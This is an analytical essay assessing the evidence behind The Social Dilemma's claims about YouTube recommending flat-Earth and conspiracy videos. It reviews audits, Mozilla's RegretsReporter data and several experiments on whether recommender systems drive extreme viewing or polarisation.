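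John Naughton of the Guardian defended the acted scenes. He argued that critics of the industry have to explain to users what is happening to them while their phones keep distracting them with treats, and that fiction can get through to people when a lecture would not. A review from Santa Clara University supports his point that this is hard to explain, noting that many keen social media users don't know that algorithms select the posts they see.

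Peter and Riemer also like the family, because it makes the subject accessible. They object to having an actor play the software. He argues with himself about what to show Ben and at one point seems to wonder whether it is right, so the algorithm appears to have a mind that could decide to behave better. This makes the algorithm seem responsible and draws attention away from the company that runs it. This is the most damaging of these criticisms, because it concerns what viewers learn and because the portrayal conflicts with the film's own speakers, who blame the business model.

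Several critics were amused that Netflix had released the film. Pixel Envy's *‘The Social Dilemma’ Dilemma* quotes Mike Masnick of the blog Techdirt, who noted that the film never mentions Netflix's own long effort to perfect a recommendation algorithm. Facebook made much the same point. The film-makers answer in the FAQ that Netflix charges a subscription, so it earns the same from someone who watches ten hours a day as from someone who watches one hour a week.

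The difference is real but smaller than they suggest. People who hardly watch Netflix are more likely to cancel, so the company still has a reason to keep them watching. In 2022 it also began selling a cheaper subscription with advertisements. When those subscribers watch for an extra hour, Netflix makes more money, as YouTube does.

### What a former insider can know

Facebook also complained that the film relied on people who hadn't been on the inside "for many years". This is true of Chaslot, who by his own dates stopped working on YouTube's recommendations in about 2011. Some reviewers made his connection to the system sound much closer than it was. Australian Book Review's *The Social Dilemma* called him the "inventor of the YouTube recommendations system", but he was an engineer who probably spent about a year on it.

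Harris told 80,000 Hours that many of the interviews dated from years earlier, before people realised social media was a problem. That is hard to reconcile with filming that began in 2018, the year Zuckerberg borrowed the Center's slogan. Harris was more convincing when he said that campaigners had needed to shout for years to get any changes, and that their language sounds exaggerated now partly because the companies responded. He accepted that YouTube had reduced its polarising effects over the previous two years. The film-makers were still revising the film in April 2020, so they could have mentioned this.

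Engineers constantly rewrite recommender systems, so Chaslot couldn't say from experience how YouTube's worked in 2020. What managers reward tends to change more slowly, especially if the company keeps making money the same way, and YouTube still earned most of its money from advertising. So he could speak with some authority about why the company might resist a change that reduced viewing, but not about how often its system still led people to flat-Earth videos.

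Chaslot's work with AlgoTransparency partly makes up for this. Its records start in 2016, and their value doesn't depend on his having worked at Google. They can show which videos YouTube suggested to his software, but not what it would have suggested to someone with years of viewing history.

The film blurs the line between what Chaslot saw at YouTube and what he estimated as an outsider. If his figure of hundreds of millions of flat-Earth recommendations covers the years after 2013, it can only be an outsider's estimate. But viewers who have already heard him say that he worked on the algorithm could easily assume he saw the figure at YouTube.

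## What the evidence says about YouTube's recommendations

The film uses the flat-Earth figure to support three claims: that YouTube often recommended conspiracy videos, that it led ordinary viewers to them, and that those viewers came to believe them. There is good evidence that YouTube often recommended such videos in late 2018. There is much weaker evidence that its recommendations drew in people who weren't already interested, or that they changed those people's minds.

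### How AlgoTransparency collected recommendations

Chaslot's program began each run with a search. To study elections, AlgoTransparency searched for a candidate's name, clicked the top suggestion six times in a row, repeated this many times and averaged the results. It used an account with no viewing history. The code was public, so anyone could change the starting phrase or the number of clicks.

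Chaslot then took the 20 videos that came up most often for a phrase and compared them with ordinary Google and YouTube search results. *Youtube and alternative facts* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2017), from a Dutch university blog, summarises his findings. When the question was whether the Earth is flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos promoted a flat Earth (18 videos, if the percentage refers to the top 20). On climate change, 70% of the recommended videos called it a hoax, compared with 25% of Google's first 20 results.

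These numbers describe what happens after a particular search, and as MIT Technology Review noted, Chaslot cherry-picked the search terms. Someone who asks YouTube whether the Earth is flat is not a typical viewer. Few people make videos arguing that the Earth is round, so a system that picked at random from videos on the subject might also turn up mostly flat-Earth ones. The comparison with YouTube's search results is the best check on this, because search draws on the same videos.

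### Where "hundreds of millions" comes from

We can't tell from Chaslot's percentages how many flat-Earth recommendations YouTube made in total. Only YouTube has the numbers needed to work that out, as he pointed out in April 2018. He asked MIT Technology Review to imagine a video with 2.5 million views. YouTube might have recommended it 50 million times, or only 500,000 times, with people sharing the video among themselves. "That's a world of difference," he said, and outsiders couldn't tell which was true.

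The flat-Earth figure goes back at least to a tweet Chaslot posted on 19 November 2018. TechnoLlama's *The disinformation factory or why YouTube loves the flat earth* reproduces it. Chaslot wrote, without giving a calculation, that the algorithm he had helped to build in 2011 still recommended the theory "by the *hundreds of millions*". He was responding to interviews that the news site Raw Story had conducted at a flat-Earth convention, where many attendees partly credited YouTube's recommendations for their belief, according to Tubefilter (2018).

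Chaslot probably estimated recommendations by working backwards from view counts. In TNW's *Algorithm researcher says ‘lying on YouTube is still a profitable business’* (2020), he describes a Frenchman whose claim that the coronavirus was man-made got nearly a million views in a few days, and adds that the algorithm had "probably" promoted him millions of times. The same reasoning gives a wide range for flat-Earth videos. The top video by Mark Sargent, a well-known believer, had nearly 1.2 million views, according to a Wired article that VideoNuze reposted. That implies about 24 million recommendations at 20 per view, the higher rate in Chaslot's example, and about 240,000 at his lower rate. A dozen videos with that many views would imply about 288 million recommendations at the higher rate and just under 3 million at the lower.

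So the figure is plausible, but it could be wrong by a factor of 100. Chaslot had tweeted a similar claim in February 2018, that the algorithm had recommended the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones more than 15 billion times. Mediaite's *Ex-Google Engineer* reported the number without explaining how he got it.

Even if YouTube made 300 million flat-Earth recommendations over three years, that would be about 270,000 a day. YouTube (2019) said its homepage alone recommended more than 200 million videos on any given day. Flat-Earth videos would then make up at most about 0.14% of recommendations, and probably far less, since YouTube shows many of those 200 million videos to more than one person.

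YouTube didn't offer its own figure, and repeated to KQED that its algorithm had changed since Chaslot left. In April 2021, Senator Chris Coons asked YouTube to commit to publishing how often it recommends each video. Its representative declined, according to Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021).

### The 2019 cut and Chaslot's own study of it

Two months after Chaslot's tweet, YouTube announced that it would begin to reduce recommendations of borderline content and harmful misinformation. Its examples were fake miracle cures, false claims about 9/11 and videos claiming that the Earth is flat. The videos remained available through search and subscriptions. Human evaluators rated videos using public guidelines, and YouTube used their ratings to train its recommender system, starting in the United States.

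Sargent noticed his views plunge, according to WIRED's *YouTube's Plot to Silence Conspiracy Theories*. YouTube said that by June the change had halved the time people spent watching borderline content it had recommended, and that by December it had cut that time by 70%. WIRED couldn't confirm either number because YouTube didn't share the underlying data.

In his most rigorous work, Chaslot tried to check those claims from outside. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, started from about 1,100 popular news and information channels. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each channel, collected the first 20 suggestions beside it, and kept the 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended most. This gave them more than 8 million recommendations. The paper lists Mozilla as Chaslot's affiliation,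 so it is also part of his work as a fellow.

The researchers couldn't watch all these videos, so they trained a classifier to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory. It used the title, description, tags and transcript, but relied most on viewers' comments. When they checked 340 videos by hand, 78% of those it had flagged were conspiratorial, and it had flagged 86% of the conspiratorial ones. To allow for false alarms, they weighted each flagged video by its estimated probability, so a video with a 70% chance of being conspiratorial counted as 0.7.

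By this measure, conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at the peak in late 2018. The share fell to 3% in early June 2019, a drop of about 70%, which broadly supports YouTube's account. But recommendations beside popular videos reach more people. When the researchers weighted for this, the share peaked at around 6%, fell, and then rebounded after May 2019. By early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

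YouTube seems to have acted mostly against whole channels. Ten channels supplied over 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and under 0.5% later. The share from five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%. Most of these five mixed conspiracy videos with legitimate ones, and the researchers suspected that YouTube treated them as trusted sources.

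Faddoul and colleagues also found relatively few recommendations of flat-Earth videos. They started from news channels, so we can't tell from their data what someone who searched for the flat Earth would have seen. Still, by the time the film reached Netflix, Chaslot had published evidence that flat-Earth videos were no longer a good example of what YouTube promoted.

The study also did not measure personalised recommendations, as its authors acknowledge, because the program sent no identifying cookies. People who often watch conspiracy videos would probably have seen more of them recommended than the program did. The results are still fairly credible, partly because two of YouTube's critics reported a large improvement that they had no obvious motive to exaggerate. They also published their list of channels and their training data.

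### What Mozilla's volunteers regretted

Mozilla instead used a browser extension, RegretsReporter, that let volunteers flag any video they regretted watching. Between July 2020 and May 2021, 37,380 people installed it, and 1,662 of them submitted 3,362 reports.

Mozilla highlighted the finding that 71% of the reports concerned videos YouTube had recommended. But it also cites an estimate that recommendations account for 70% of all viewing time. If the volunteers watched in the same way, recommended videos would make up about 70% of the reports even if they were no worse than other videos.

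The rates at which volunteers regretted videos are better evidence. They regretted 13.9 of every 10,000 recommended videos they watched, compared with 9.6 of every 10,000 they found through search. By these figures, the rate for recommended videos was about 45% higher, though Mozilla gives the difference as 40%. The overall rate was 17.5 per 10,000 in countries where English isn't the main language and 11.0 elsewhere. This may be partly because YouTube introduced its 2019 changes in English-speaking countries first.

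People can regret watching a video that isn't harmful. Research assistants at the University of Exeter reviewed 1,141 of the reports and judged that about 12% of the videos broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't have been recommended. The volunteers had chosen to install a tool for complaining about YouTube, and Mozilla accepts that they may not represent YouTube's users. People expect a search to return what they asked for, so they may regret an unwanted recommendation more readily than a search result.

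YouTube replied that recommended borderline videos made up "significantly below 1%" of viewing, according to TNW (2021). This is consistent with Mozilla's findings, because people can regret watching a video that YouTube doesn't consider borderline. Outsiders can't check the figure, since YouTube doesn't publish its definition of borderline.

AlgoTransparency encouraged its visitors to use RegretsReporter, but there is no sign that Chaslot worked on the study. He isn't listed among the report's authors, in its expert working group or in its acknowledgements.

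### Who ends up watching extreme videos

None of this shows that YouTube leads ordinary viewers from harmless videos to extreme ones. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) sorted nearly 800 political channels into groups and traced how recommendations moved viewers between them. They concluded that the system instead favoured mainstream and politically neutral channels and discouraged people from visiting radical ones.

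The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others objected that Ledwich and Zaitsev had collected recommendations without logging in. A rabbit hole is supposed to form as the system learns what a person watches, and an anonymous visitor gives it very little to learn from. This is a serious objection, but it applies equally to AlgoTransparency's early counts and to Chaslot's study with Faddoul and Farid. Ledwich and Zaitsev's findings, published in December 2019, may also partly reflect the changes YouTube had made that year.

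Annie Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by recording what real people did. Their 2023 paper in *Science Advances* combined survey answers with browsing data that 1,181 Americans provided in 2020. A small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment did most of the viewing of extremist channels and of "alternative" channels that can serve as a gateway to them. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites.

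The researchers also looked for rabbit holes, cases in which someone followed a recommendation from a milder channel to a more extreme one. They found 108, or 0.02% of the video visits they recorded, according to Reason (2022). When they excluded people who already subscribed to similar channels, the share fell to 0.012%.

Reason took this as evidence against the idea that large numbers of unsuspecting viewers stumble on far-right videos. Campaigners had drawn a different lesson from an earlier version of the research, which the Anti-Defamation League published in 2021. Mozilla's *Congratulations YouTube now show your work* cited that version's finding that YouTube was much more likely to recommend extremist videos to people who had already watched some. Both readings fit the data, because YouTube rarely introduced people to extremist channels but did help those who already watched them to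 find more.

A low rate doesn't by itself make the problem trivial, because rare events can add up on a platform of this size. A rate of 0.02% is one visit in 5,000, which would mean 200,000 cases for every billion videos watched if it held everywhere. The sample was American and fairly small, so there is no good reason to assume that it does.

### What the recommender system adds

Researchers can't use browsing records to fully separate what viewers want from what YouTube suggests. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues tried to separate the two in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), which *PNAS* published the following year. They used more than 150 Google accounts and viewing histories from a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. Several automated accounts first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube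 would treat them like that person. One then kept copying the person's choices, while the others followed fixed rules, such as always taking the top recommendation.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that, on average, relying on recommendations alone led to less partisan viewing than real people's own choices did. The difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. For example, if a person's next 100 videos included 40 highly partisan ones, while an account with the same history that only followed recommendations got 25, the person's choices would account for the extra 15, and the recommender system would have had a moderating influence. When accounts with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the suggestions beside the video adjusted within about 30 videos, though the homepage took longer.

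This is the strongest evidence against the rabbit-hole story as the film tells it, but it isn't conclusive. The histories came from people who had already used YouTube, some for years, so earlier recommendations may have helped form the tastes that the researchers treated as the viewers' own. The researchers also limit their conclusion to the period since the 2019 changes. Partisan videos are also different from conspiracy videos, which YouTube had specifically targeted.

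Other audits have had less reassuring results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble, particularly for right-leaning users. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand show that small decisions by researchers, such as whether to log in, make it hard to draw valid conclusions from audits of YouTube.

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from measuring different things. Some studies use automated accounts that always accept the top suggestion. This shows what YouTube offers, but most people ignore most suggestions. Other studies use records of real viewing, which show what people accept but not what they would have watched without the suggestions. YouTube also keeps changing the system, so an audit from 2018 and another from 2021 can have different results and both be correct.

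### Do recommendations change what people believe?

Interviews with flat-Earthers suggest that YouTube videos can persuade some people that the Earth is flat. Colavito's *Study flat earthers believe because of YouTube conspiracy videos* quotes the Guardian's report on researchers who interviewed 30 people at flat-Earth conferences. All but one said they hadn't considered the Earth flat two years earlier and had changed their minds after watching conspiracy videos on YouTube. But the researchers interviewed only people at these conferences, so they would have missed anyone who watched the same videos and wasn't persuaded. The interviews therefore don't show how many people the videos persuade, or how much YouTube's recommendations contributed.

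Naijia Liu and colleagues tested persuasion in four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants, reported in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (*PNAS*, 2025). They built a video site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage. Some participants got balanced recommendations, while others got recommendations slanted towards one side. To imitate a rabbit hole, the researchers also showed some people a series of increasingly extreme videos.

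The researchers detected no consistent effect on participants' opinions about either policy, though they accept that even experiments of this size can miss small effects. They argue that people who claim that algorithms polarise users now bear the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a single session about familiar political questions, on which many Americans have already made up their minds, but less convincing for months of viewing or for a subject like the shape of the Earth, on which most people have never had to defend their view.

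Longer exposure did matter in an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, which Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used the site more and became more conservative on some current issues, including the war in Ukraine. Those who moved the other way showed no comparable change, perhaps because they kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Switching feeds didn't change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

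### Would a different ranking rule help?

Chaslot wanted YouTube to reward videos that people were glad to have watched, and the company now describes its aim in similar terms. YouTube's *Recommendations* page refers to "relevant and satisfying viewing experiences" and mentions viewing behaviour, likes, dislikes, satisfaction surveys and the quality of a channel. In a 2019 announcement, YouTube listed "time well spent", the Center's old slogan, among the things it measured. These statements don't show how YouTube weights these factors.

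Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on Twitter in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). In early 2023 they asked 806 users about tweets from their engagement-driven feed and from a chronological feed. In the engagement-driven feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had picked. Ranking by what users said they wanted reduced the angry and hostile material, but it may also have shown them less from the other political side. Chaslot's remedy could therefore reduce one harm that the film describes and worsen another.

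In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 American election campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes either up or down. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount. The effect was modest, though the experiment was short.

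These results may not carry over to YouTube. X shows people a stream of short posts, many of them about politics, whereas YouTube viewers choose one video at a time and may watch it for an hour. A fair test would require changing YouTube's ranking and following the same viewers for months, which the company could do far more easily than outsiders.

Mozilla's *RegretsReporter user controls study* was a randomised experiment on YouTube's viewer controls, not its ranking rule. Volunteers were given a button for rejecting recommendations. For some, the button sent YouTube a real signal, such as a dislike, but for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla reported in 2022 that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of similar unwanted recommendations, while a dislike prevented only 12%.
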